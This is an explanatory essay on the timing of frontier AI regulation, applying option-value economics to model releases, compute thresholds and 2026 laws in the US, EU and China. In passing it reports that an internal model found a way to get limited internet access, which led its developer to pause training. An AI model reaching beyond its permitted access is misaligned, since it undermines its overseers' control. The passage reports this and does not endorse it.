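# Regulating frontier AI now or learning first: option value and irreversibility

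## The choice between regulating frontier AI now and learning first

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments that want to regulate it must decide when as well as how. A legislature in late 2026 does not know whether the next generation of models will do serious harm, for instance by helping criminals attack a power grid or by acting outside their developers' control. It can restrict those models now, on the evidence it has, or it can wait, watch how the present models behave, and legislate once it knows more.

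Regulating now and waiting may each turn out badly. If the legislature restricts models that would have done no harm, the public loses whatever those models would have contributed, and the restriction may remain in force long after it is clearly unnecessary. If the legislature waits and the models prove dangerous, copies may already be on thousands of computers that no authority can reach. Economists have a theory for decisions made under uncertainty, when more information arrives over time and some steps are hard to reverse. They developed it for projects such as dams and mines, and writers on AI policy have since adopted it.

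### The basic concepts

A model stops being a frontier model when someone builds a more capable one, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max among the new models of November 2026, and both will probably look ordinary before long.

A law that named particular models would go out of date at that pace, so legislators look for something to measure. They often choose compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). This count measures how much computing was done, but not what it was used for. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which legal duties apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than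 10^26 operations. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the count includes the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

Training a model sets its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that, together with some software, makes up the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and can switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Chinese companies have tended to publish their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says this has won them trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue.

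A decision is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or very costly. This is often because of sunk costs, meaning money that cannot be recovered if the decision is later reversed. For example, if a company builds a laboratory to comply with a testing law and the legislature then repeals the law, the company does not get back what it spent.

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly step later instead of now. Suppose a couple pays a small fee to hold a flat for a month while a surveyor inspects it. They have an option on the flat, which they exercise by signing the purchase contract. The fee is worth paying only if the survey could change their minds and the contract is hard to get out of. If they could return the flat for a full refund, they would sign today. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping a choice open when information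 will arrive before the decision has to be made. A legislature considering a new AI law also has an option, which it exercises by adopting the law.

### Kinds of regulation

"Regulation" covers such different measures that a good argument against one may not apply to another. When to adopt a measure depends on how much would be lost if it proved unnecessary, and how much of that loss would remain after repeal.

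Reporting duties are the cheapest option. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. New York's fuller set of duties applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For companies of that size, the expense is mostly staff time, and most of it would end if the law were repealed. Reporting duties also produce information. A legislature can therefore adopt them while it is still deciding on other rules.

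Outside testing and audits cost more, because someone has to build the capacity for them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, supports giving independent evaluators access to the companies' internal models, although he describes himself as cautious about new regulation. He doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand the systems. He is also wary of private testing firms modeled on the credit rating agencies, which before the financial crisis took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. An audit requirement is somewhat harder to undo than a reporting duty, because it creates an industry that depends on it and will presumably lobby to keep it.

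Licensing shifts the burden to the developer, who may not go ahead until an authority agrees. China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would work this way for the transfer of frontier models abroad. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the criteria, any one of which would be enough to require a licence: two trillion or more parameters, at least 10^26 operations of training compute, or a place in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard. Exporting models with strong hacking abilities would be banned outright. When a licensing authority wrongly refuses or delays a product, nobody sees what they would have had, so the mistake is noticed and corrected more slowly than if the authority had let a bad product through.

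Some bills would give the government a power to hold in reserve. The FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both. Such a power has fairly few drawbacks until somebody uses it, and in economists' terms the legislature acquires an option without yet exercising it. Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" programme takes a similar approach. However, a shutdown order works only on a closed model and does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

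A pause sacrifices the most for each month it lasts. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A pause is simple to lift in principle, but this one depends on Congress setting up an agency, and if Congress failed to agree on one, the pause would continue without a vote to prolong it. The definition of superintelligence is also a problem, because existing coding agents arguably meet one of the bill's criteria, the ability to accelerate AI research. Lorica raises a similar doubt about proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count.

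Liability rules, which let victims sue developers or operators, differ somewhat from all of these because they leave companies free to act and make them pay for harm afterwards. They therefore suit harms that money can repair. Lorica also points out that insurers have little historical data for pricing the risk.

### Early mistakes and late discoveries

Opponents of early rules argue that a legislature writing now will lock in its mistakes. It has to base definitions and thresholds on the technology it knows. Once companies have paid to comply and agencies have hired staff, both have a reason to defend the rule even if it does not work. Developers build what the rule allows, so a better alternative may never be discovered.

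The European Union offers some support for this. Its AI Act set dates for duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and in July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards had come late and national authorities were behind schedule. The legislature had committed to deadlines before anyone had worked out what compliance meant. The cost of such errors is harder to estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the US federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the sum rests on the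 group's own assumptions.

Supporters of early rules argue that AI capabilities will have spread beyond recall while governments are still studying them. Publishing a model's weights is quick, and there is no way to undo it. In November the College Board, which runs a US university entrance examination, confirmed that hackers had broken into one of its systems. Preliminary findings point to ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that remained in use even though, according to Xinhua, the FBI had already warned of attacks with it on American companies and government agencies since August. China's draft export controls would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Whatever the reasons for the exemption, export controls could hardly bring such technology back.

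Both claims have exceptions. Legislatures can undo AI rules, at least recent ones. The EU postponed its rules, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On the other side, some of the most capable models are closed, and their developers can stop, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in the autumn after an internal model found a way to get limited internet access. So the dispute is about how often each kind of mistake would be hard to undo, and how bad it would be.

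### Two meanings of waiting

Both camps can appeal to the theory of real options. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, combine it with the case for caution in a single paper. They recommend that policymakers err on the side of caution, given the potential for what they call "near-existential harm". They also treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, which means governments should keep watching and be willing to revisit their decisions.

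This is not a contradiction, because the theory does not settle which course of action counts as waiting. In the case of the flat, holding off counts as waiting because signing is hard to reverse and holding off is not. With AI, two steps may be hard to reverse, and different people take them. For opponents of early rules, the step is adopting a law, and waiting means leaving the law as it is while companies go on releasing models. Rinehart's case for waiting is of this kind. For supporters, the step is releasing a model, and waiting means holding the release back until the test results are in. Each side's version of waiting would therefore allow something that the other side thinks is permanent.

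In the United States, a dispute over federal and state law complicates the choice between regulating now and learning first. One proposal in Congress would stop states from making certain AI rules for three years. The proposal is itself a law with a fixed term, though it looks like a way of holding off on regulation, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that states could not respond to new risks while it lasted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned that conflicting state rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

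### The position in December 2026

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had binding duties since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the United States, the binding frontier rules come from the states. California's have applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the FRONTIER Act is being rewritten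 (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but none of the mandatory federal bills has become law. China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, and since 16 October its exporters have had to register transfers of listed AI technologies. China imposed that duty while the licences and bans in its export proposal were still in draft.

Most binding rules on American developers today thus require disclosure and reporting, and Congress has not used its options to license or to pause. Whether a legislature should use such an option now depends on how likely a harmful capability is to stay in circulation once the harm is known, and how likely an unnecessary rule is to stay in force once it is known to be unnecessary. It also depends on how soon the evidence arrives, and whether it comes with time or only through wider use of the models. The other factors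 are how likely the government is to be able and willing to act on the evidence, which is worth little otherwise, and what rival companies and countries do in the meantime.

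## How the value of waiting for information is calculated

The theory of waiting for information began with decisions about land, such as whether to flood a wild valley for a dam. Economists used to estimate the average benefits of building the dam and of leaving the valley untouched, then recommend the option with the larger figure. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counts himself among the analysts who worked this way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticized studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain outcomes as certain. They found that a planner who relies on averages will tend to develop too soon if the development can't be undone and better information is coming.

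Henry (1974) reached this conclusion the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, from the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

### The land model

Economists now mostly define quasi-option value as Hanemann (1989) did in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain this definition with a tract of wild land and two periods, the present and the future. A planner can develop the land now or later but cannot restore it. She knows what development would bring now, but not what the land will be worth in the future, developed or wild, because researchers may find something valuable in it, such as a medicinal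 plant. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so she does best by developing all of the land or none.

Let B1(0) and B1(1) be the first-period benefits of leaving the land wild and of developing it, and B2(0) and B2(1) the corresponding benefits in the second period. E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability, and max for the larger of two figures. Developing now is then worth

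B1(1) + E[B2(1)]

whether or not any news arrives, because the planner can no longer act on it. Holding back has two possible values. If she ignores the prospect of news, she compares the two averages for the second period and plans on the better one:

B1(0) + max{E[B2(0)], E[B2(1)]}

If she expects to learn the truth before the second period, she can plan to choose the better use in each case, and only then take the average:

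B1(0) + E[max{B2(0), B2(1)}]

Quasi-option value is the last figure minus the one before it. It cannot be negative, since a planner who chooses after the news can always make the choice she would have made without it. (Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality.)

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of maize that grows in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major maize viruses, so breeders might one day use it to make maize cheaper to grow. Some of the figures in the example are real and others hypothetical. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. Under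 the correct rule, a planner should develop only if the present benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million, whereas a planner who considered only expected values would develop if they were greater by any amount.

### A worked example

The same calculation works for the release of an AI model, illustrated here with invented numbers. A company wants to release a model that is harmless with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. Once released, a harmless model brings society a gain of 10 per period, and a harmful one brings a loss of 30 per period. There are two periods, a gain next period counts as much as a gain today, and nobody can recall the model after release. The government can allow the release now, or it can impose a hold, which postpones the release by one period, and then decide again. The government is risk-neutral, meaning that it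 judges each option only by its average outcome.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) | 4 |
| Hold, then decide without news | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Hold, then decide knowing the truth | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

A government that expects no news should allow the release, because releasing now is worth 4 and holding is worth only 2, since a hold gives up one period's expected gain. If the government will know the truth by the second period, it can hold the model until then, release it if it is harmless and block it otherwise. Holding is then worth 8, compared with 4 for releasing now. The quasi-option value is 8 minus 2, or 6, and it makes holding the better choice even though the government is not risk-averse.

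The 6 is the chance of harm multiplied by the loss that the government could still prevent, 0.2 × 30. The gain from a harmless model doesn't affect it. According to what economists call the "bad news principle", the value of waiting before an irreversible step depends on the outcomes in which one would regret taking it. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) credits the term to Ben Bernanke.

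Releasing at once can still be better than waiting. If a harmless model brought a gain of 20 a period, the quasi-option value would still be 6, but a hold would give up an expected 10 in the first period. Releasing at once would be worth 20 and holding 16. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, as long as one counts the irreversibility among its costs.

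According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. In the example, a hold would be a mistake if the government could fully recall a harmful model after one period, because releasing now would then be worth 10 (an expected 2 in the first period and 8 in the second). A hold would also be a mistake if no new information were coming.

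Holding can still be better than releasing now when the news is imperfect. Suppose the government can run a test in the first period that catches half of all harmful models and never flags a safe one. It would still release a harmful model with probability 0.1. Holding would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 5, slightly more than releasing now. The quasi-option value would fall from 6 to 3.

The result also depends on the probability of harm. With perfect news, a hold beats immediate release once that probability exceeds one in seven, about 14%. Above 25%, the release has a negative expected value, so a government would refuse it even without considering quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes this point about any project that loses money on average. In this example, then, the theory changes the decision about whether to release now only between 14% and 25%. Above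 that range, a government may still need the theory to decide whether to keep studying the model, because at a 30% chance of harm the release would still turn out well seven times out of ten.

### How to use the figure

Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the net benefit of preservation. The economist Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused the two. The net benefit can be negative even when quasi-option value is positive. In the version of the example with a gain of 20, holding is worth 4 less than releasing, yet the quasi-option value is still 6.

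They did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is not an additional benefit that an analyst can measure separately and add to the total. Someone who has correctly calculated that holding is worth 8 has already included it. The figure is useful as a correction for people who have used averages. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a kind of tax on development. In the example, the government would subtract 6 from the value of releasing now, leaving −2, and compare this with the 2 it had calculated for holding.

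The quasi-option value of 6 also differs from what the government should be willing to pay for the information. Without news, the best it can do is release at once, for 4. With news it can get 8, so it should pay up to 4 for a study that settles the matter in time. The quasi-option value is larger because it assumes the government will hold the model back and measures how much the news adds to the value of doing so, as Fisher and Hanemann explain in their later paper. A government that would otherwise have released the model has to subtract the expected gain of 2 that it gives up by holding.

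### The investment version

Financial economists developed a similar theory by comparing investments to stock options. McDonald and Siegel published the standard model in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Dixit and Pindyck made it widely known in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory is like the holder of a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. Under the traditional rule, the firm should invest whenever the project's net present value is positive, meaning that the expected income, discounted to today, exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck objected that this rule leaves out the value of the option the firm gives up.

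Fisher explains their argument with a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the factory costs 1,000 and the interest rate is 10%. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will move to either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. The expected income is worth 1,100 today, so investing now has a net present value of 100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up, and the factory will then be worth 1,650. The firm therefore has a one-half chance of a 650 profit next year, which is worth about 295 today. That is nearly three times the value of investing now, even though the firm loses a year's sales by waiting.

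In the full model the value of the project changes continuously and at random, and the firm can invest at any time. The best plan is to wait until the value reaches some threshold X and invest at that moment. Let I be the cost and V the value today. When the firm invests it gains X − I. A unit of money due on that day is worth (V/X)^b today, where b is a number greater than 1. A higher threshold thus brings a larger profit, but later, and perhaps never. The firm therefore looks for the X that makes

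(X − I) × (V/X)^b

as large as possible, and a little calculus gives

X = I × b/(b − 1)

The value of b depends on the interest rate i, the payout rate y and the volatility v. The payout rate is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which the firm goes without while it waits. Volatility measures how much the project's value typically fluctuates in a year. With these symbols, b is the positive solution of

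½v² × b(b − 1) + (i − y)b − i = 0

In the standard textbook case, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%. The middle term disappears, and the equation reduces to b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2. The multiple b/(b − 1) is then also 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. For example, suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 100 today. A plan to invest when the project's value reaches 150 is worth 22 now, compared with 25 for a plan to invest at 200 and 24 for a plan to invest at 250.

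The multiple is sensitive to these assumptions. At 40% volatility, the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost, and at 10%, about 1.4 times. Raising the payout rate to 8%, with volatility back at 20%, also lowers the multiple to about 1.4, because waiting now means giving up larger payouts. Nobody has measured a comparable volatility for the harms or benefits of AI models, so there is no reason to require the benefits of a release, or of a rule, to be exactly twice its costs. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to AI: greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer, and greater losses from delay are a reason to act sooner.

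The irreversible step in this model can be a regulation as well as a factory. Pindyck applies the reasoning to environmental rules, which impose sunk costs on companies and so give regulators a reason to wait. He adds that irreversible environmental damage is a reason to act sooner.

### Two kinds of option value

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what new information adds once the government has decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the government gains by being able to wait at all, compared with having to decide now or never. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two values differ, though they look similar and Fisher had tried to prove them the same. Traeger worked out the exact relation, which he later published in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

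In the release example, the quasi-option value is 6 and the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense is 4. The latter is 4 because a government that had to decide now or never would allow the release and get 4, while one that can wait and learn gets 8. The difference of 2 between the two values is the expected gain from the first period, which the government loses by waiting whether or not it learns anything. Mensink and Requate treat this loss as a separate term, the pure postponement value, which is −2 here.

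Both concepts lead to the right decision if used correctly. Dixit and Pindyck's is simpler, because the government should wait whenever it is positive. With quasi-option value, Traeger shows that the net present value of releasing the model must exceed the sum of the quasi-option value and what he calls the simple option value. The latter is the value of being able to release the model later, even if the government learns nothing while it waits. It is easy to overlook this and compare the net present value with the quasi-option value alone.

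Suppose a harmless model brought a gain of 12 a period instead of 10. The net present value of releasing now would be 7.2, which is more than the quasi-option value of 6. But adding the simple option value of 3.6 to the quasi-option value gives 9.6, which is more than 7.2, so the government should still hold.

All these figures leave out discounting, which makes waiting less attractive. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing. Going ahead now yields an average net gain of 1. Waiting to learn the project's value before deciding raises the average to 1.5, but the gain comes one period later. Waiting is therefore better only if the decision-maker values a unit next period at more than two-thirds of a unit today.

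### When better information does not favour restraint

The results so far apply to all-or-nothing choices. Many real decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how many customers to give access to a new model. Hanemann noted that some of his conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land. In such cases, the prospect of better information can even be a reason for less restraint now.

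Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general condition for whether the prospect of more information makes development today more or less attractive. The condition concerns the effect of a little more development today on the best result the planner can expect later, given what she believes by then. Good information moves her beliefs towards certainty in one direction or the other, while poor information leaves them near the middle. If that effect is a concave function of her beliefs (the curve bends downwards), its average falls as beliefs spread out, so more information makes development today less attractive. If the function is convex (the curve bends upwards), more information makes development today more attractive.

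The release example meets the condition for restraint. Releasing now takes away the government's right to refuse later. If the government still thinks in the second period that the chance of harm is 20%, it would not have refused anyway, so it loses nothing. If it knows the truth by then, there is a 20% chance that it would have refused and avoided a loss of 30, so it loses 6 on average.

The prospect of learning can lead someone to save less now, even though saving keeps more choices open. Suppose someone spreads her wealth over three periods and will learn, before the second, how well her later savings will pay. The irreversibility effect suggests that she will save more in the first period. Epstein showed that she does if she is quite willing to shift spending from one period to another. If she prefers to spend about the same in every period, she saves less, because the information will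 help her manage the later periods better and she can spend some of that gain now.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the consumption of a substance that may be toxic, where scientists are expected to learn more about the danger. Expecting better information can be a reason to cut back until the results are in, but it can also make consuming the substance now less worrying, because people can adjust once they know how dangerous it is. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice as large as risk aversion. Prudence here means, roughly, how strongly a person wants to set something aside when the future becomes more uncertain. For a common type of preferences, in which people's attitude to proportional gains and losses does not depend on their wealth, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1.

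In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair and David Ulph found that the prospect of learning more does not necessarily mean that emissions should be lower today. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, but governments that have emitted too much can partly make up for it by emitting less later. Their past emissions constrain them only if they would later want emissions below zero and have no way to achieve that.

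Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argue that several of the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may survive when a condition fails. They also reinterpret one of Epstein's counterexamples, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of information leads the firm to buy fewer machines or more, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Epstein took this as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that the firm moves towards flexibility in both cases, because buying fewer machines is not always the more flexible choice. If workers are a poor substitute, a firm with more machines can vary its output more.

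They accept that the savings example is an exception, but consider it a rather special one. In their simulations, it came from an unwillingness to shift spending between periods, not from risk aversion. The effect holds if benefits add up over time, as they do in most cost-benefit analysis. This supports applying it to the simple release example, where the choice is all or nothing and the payoffs add up. The support is weaker for a gradual release of a model that might do enormous damage, since people may not accept gains in one period as compensation for a disaster in another.

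### When only development produces the information

In the examples so far, the information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead, which is learning by waiting. Freeman, and independently Miller and Lad, pointed out that sometimes the only way to get the information is to develop, which is learning by doing. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development. They give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company cannot be sure how much oil there is without drilling exploratory wells. But they doubt that such cases are typical. Researchers can study the medicinal properties of a wild plant without clearing its habitat, and for most environmental damage the information comes from research rather than development.

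It also matters how much development is needed to learn the truth. Freeman assumed that even the smallest amount would reveal everything, in which case a small trial is enough. Suppose that in the release example a hold produces no news, but the company can release the model to a tenth of its users. The gains and losses are then a tenth as large, and by the second period everyone knows the truth. A harmless model brings 1 in the first period and 10 in the second, after a full release. A harmful one causes a loss of 3 in each period, because the released copies cannot be recalled. The trial is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 6, or 7.6. That is much more than the 4 from releasing the model to everyone at once or the 2 from holding it without news, but slightly less than the 8 the government could have had if a hold had produced the same news.

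A larger trial is worth less because it exposes more people to a model that may be harmful without revealing anything more. A trial on half the users would be worth 6. If only a full release shows whether the model is harmful, the value drops back to 4, because the government learns this too late to act on it.

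## When regulating and not regulating are both hard to undo

In the release example, the government could lift a hold at any time, and only the release was permanent. Real rules are rarely so easy to drop. Since the 1990s, economists who study pollution have worked on the problem of choosing when both regulating and not regulating are hard to undo.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two effects that work in opposite directions. Coal-burning utilities that are required to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, cannot recover the expense if the sulphur turns out to do little harm. This sunk cost is a reason to wait for more information. But some of the damage that scrubbers prevent would have been permanent, and preventing it is what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit" of acting early, which is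 a reason to hurry. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it makes the rule look better than it is by omitting the first and worse by omitting the second. We cannot tell from theory alone which error is larger.

Pindyck gives a numerical example in his later paper on optimal timing. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Every ton in the environment now costs society $20 a year. In ten years this cost will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The government can end the emissions permanently, now or in ten years, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. The discount rate is 4%.

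A ton emitted today causes 20/(0.04 + 0.02), or about $333, of damage over its lifetime. A permanent flow of 300,000 tons a year therefore causes damage worth $2.5 billion today. Ending the emissions now has a net benefit of $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

If the government waits and the damage rises to $30, ending the emissions will bring a net benefit of $1.75 billion. If the damage falls to $10, the benefit will be $1.25 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government will leave the industry alone. Waiting therefore gives a one-half chance of $1.75 billion in ten years, which is worth $587 million today. That is $87 million more than acting now, even though the industry pollutes for another decade.

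Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. The table gives the net benefit of each choice in millions of dollars, calculated from Pindyck's formulas.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 500 | 587 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year | 1,000 | 838 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 | 500 | 1,005 | Wait |
| Both of these changes | 1,000 | 1,341 | Wait |
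| Original figures, but repeal recovers 90% of the cost | 684 | 587 | Act now |

In this simple model, slower decay matters only because each ton does more damage in total, although Pindyck presents it as greater irreversibility. If the yearly damage per ton were reduced to keep the total the same, waiting would again be better by $87 million. The second row therefore mainly shows that a government should deal with a bigger problem sooner.

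Widening the range of future damage from $10–30 to $0–40 leaves the average unchanged but makes waiting much more attractive, because a government that has acted will regret it more if damage turns out to be $0 rather than $10. This is the bad news principle. Pindyck calls it a "good news principle" here because low damage is good news for society, even though it makes the rule a waste of money.

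In the last row, the government can repeal the rule after ten years and society recovers 90% of the cost, which is possible if most of the cost is ongoing spending that would stop on repeal. Acting now is better by $98 million. If society could recover less than 62.5%, the government would keep the rule even when damage was low, because letting the pollution resume would cost more than repeal saved. Acting now is better only if the recoverable share exceeds about 75%. Pindyck adds that companies and consumers who think the rule might be repealed will delay some of their spending until they know, which makes the recoverable share larger.

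### What raises or lowers the threshold

In the fuller version of the model, the damage per ton changes continuously, and the government can act at any time but should wait until the damage reaches a threshold. With the same costs and a volatility of 20% a year, that threshold is $16 per ton in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and $32 in Pindyck's. The textbook investment case has the same factor of two because the mathematics is the same.

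At 40% volatility, the threshold rises to about $60. A higher discount rate, a more expensive policy and faster decay of the pollutant also raise it. It falls if people expect the damage to grow. With expected growth of 1% a year, Pindyck's formula gives a threshold of about $25. The size of the industry doesn't affect the threshold in this version, because he assumes that cleanup costs rise in proportion to emissions.

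Some of Pindyck's other formulas were wrong, as he and two colleagues acknowledged in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck 2011). The thresholds given here come from the case in which damage is proportional to the stock of pollution. Framstad (2011) confirmed Pindyck's solution for that case with a complete proof in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*.

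More uncertainty always means more delay in Pindyck's models. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to a stream of future costs, whereas waiting a month allows only one more month of emissions. This is plausible for a factory's emissions but less so for an open-weight model, since a developer can publish the weights in an afternoon and that single release may do all the damage. Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to treat all the costs of a policy as sunk.

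Different kinds of uncertainty can also have different effects on when a government acts. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that does not know whether the damage from pollution is on a rising or a falling trend, and learns which by watching it. More volatility around the trend still leads the government to act later. But if the two possible trends are steeper, and so further apart, it acts earlier on average. A legislature unsure whether AI harms are growing fast or shrinking fast is therefore in a different position from one that sees them fluctuate from year to year.

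### Which effect is usually larger

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the same conflict for a pollutant that accumulates. A government that expects to learn more may want lower emissions today, in case the damage proves severe, or less investment in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pindyck summarizes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning meant lower emissions today as long as pollution control involved no sunk costs. Once some of the costs were sunk, faster learning could raise or lower emissions.

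He also estimated both effects in a simulation of the climate and the economy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). The accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on how much to do before the uncertainty was resolved, and the irreversibility of investment in pollution control had a small one. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, take this to mean that only the irreversibility of investment matters. They explain the asymmetry by noting that a country can buy more equipment if it has too little, but has already spent the money if it has too much.

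Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, likewise describe the economic effect as "often larger" than the effect of irreversible damage. They then reconsider this for cases where damage becomes permanent beyond a tipping point, and conclude that people's beliefs about how irreversible the damage is may help explain why environmental policy disputes persist.

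These findings depend on what counts as irreversible. Kolstad and the Ulphs both test whether a government would later want to emit less than nothing, which is rare in climate models. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, instead define a stock of gas as irreversible if it never decays. In their model the stock also raises the probability of a catastrophe, whereas in Kolstad's work that probability does not depend on what people do. They find, "loosely speaking", that the accumulation of gases has the stronger effect. But their model does not directly test Kolstad's result, because nobody in it can act on new information.

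The finding that sunk costs usually matter more is therefore weak evidence about AI. In the climate simulations, it is hardly ever desirable to push emissions below zero. The equivalent for AI is removing copies of a model that already exist, and a government would want to do that every time an open-weight model proved dangerous. The comparison with climate is closer for a closed model that the developer can switch off.

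Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, use the example of the Asian carp to show how sunk costs can lead a government to act too late. The carp have spread north through the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes, and nobody expects to be able to eradicate them once they establish themselves there. Sims and Finnoff compare an economic threshold, where the problem becomes bad enough to justify an expensive response, with an environmental threshold, where the damage becomes irreversible. If the fish reach the economic threshold first, the government can still prevent the damage, but if they reach the environmental threshold first, a government that waits until the expense is justified will be too late to prevent it.

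Sims's earlier summary of this research in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* lists both political inflexibility and sunk costs as sources of economic irreversibility. An AI rule that costs companies little may therefore still be hard to repeal.

### The release example with both irreversibilities

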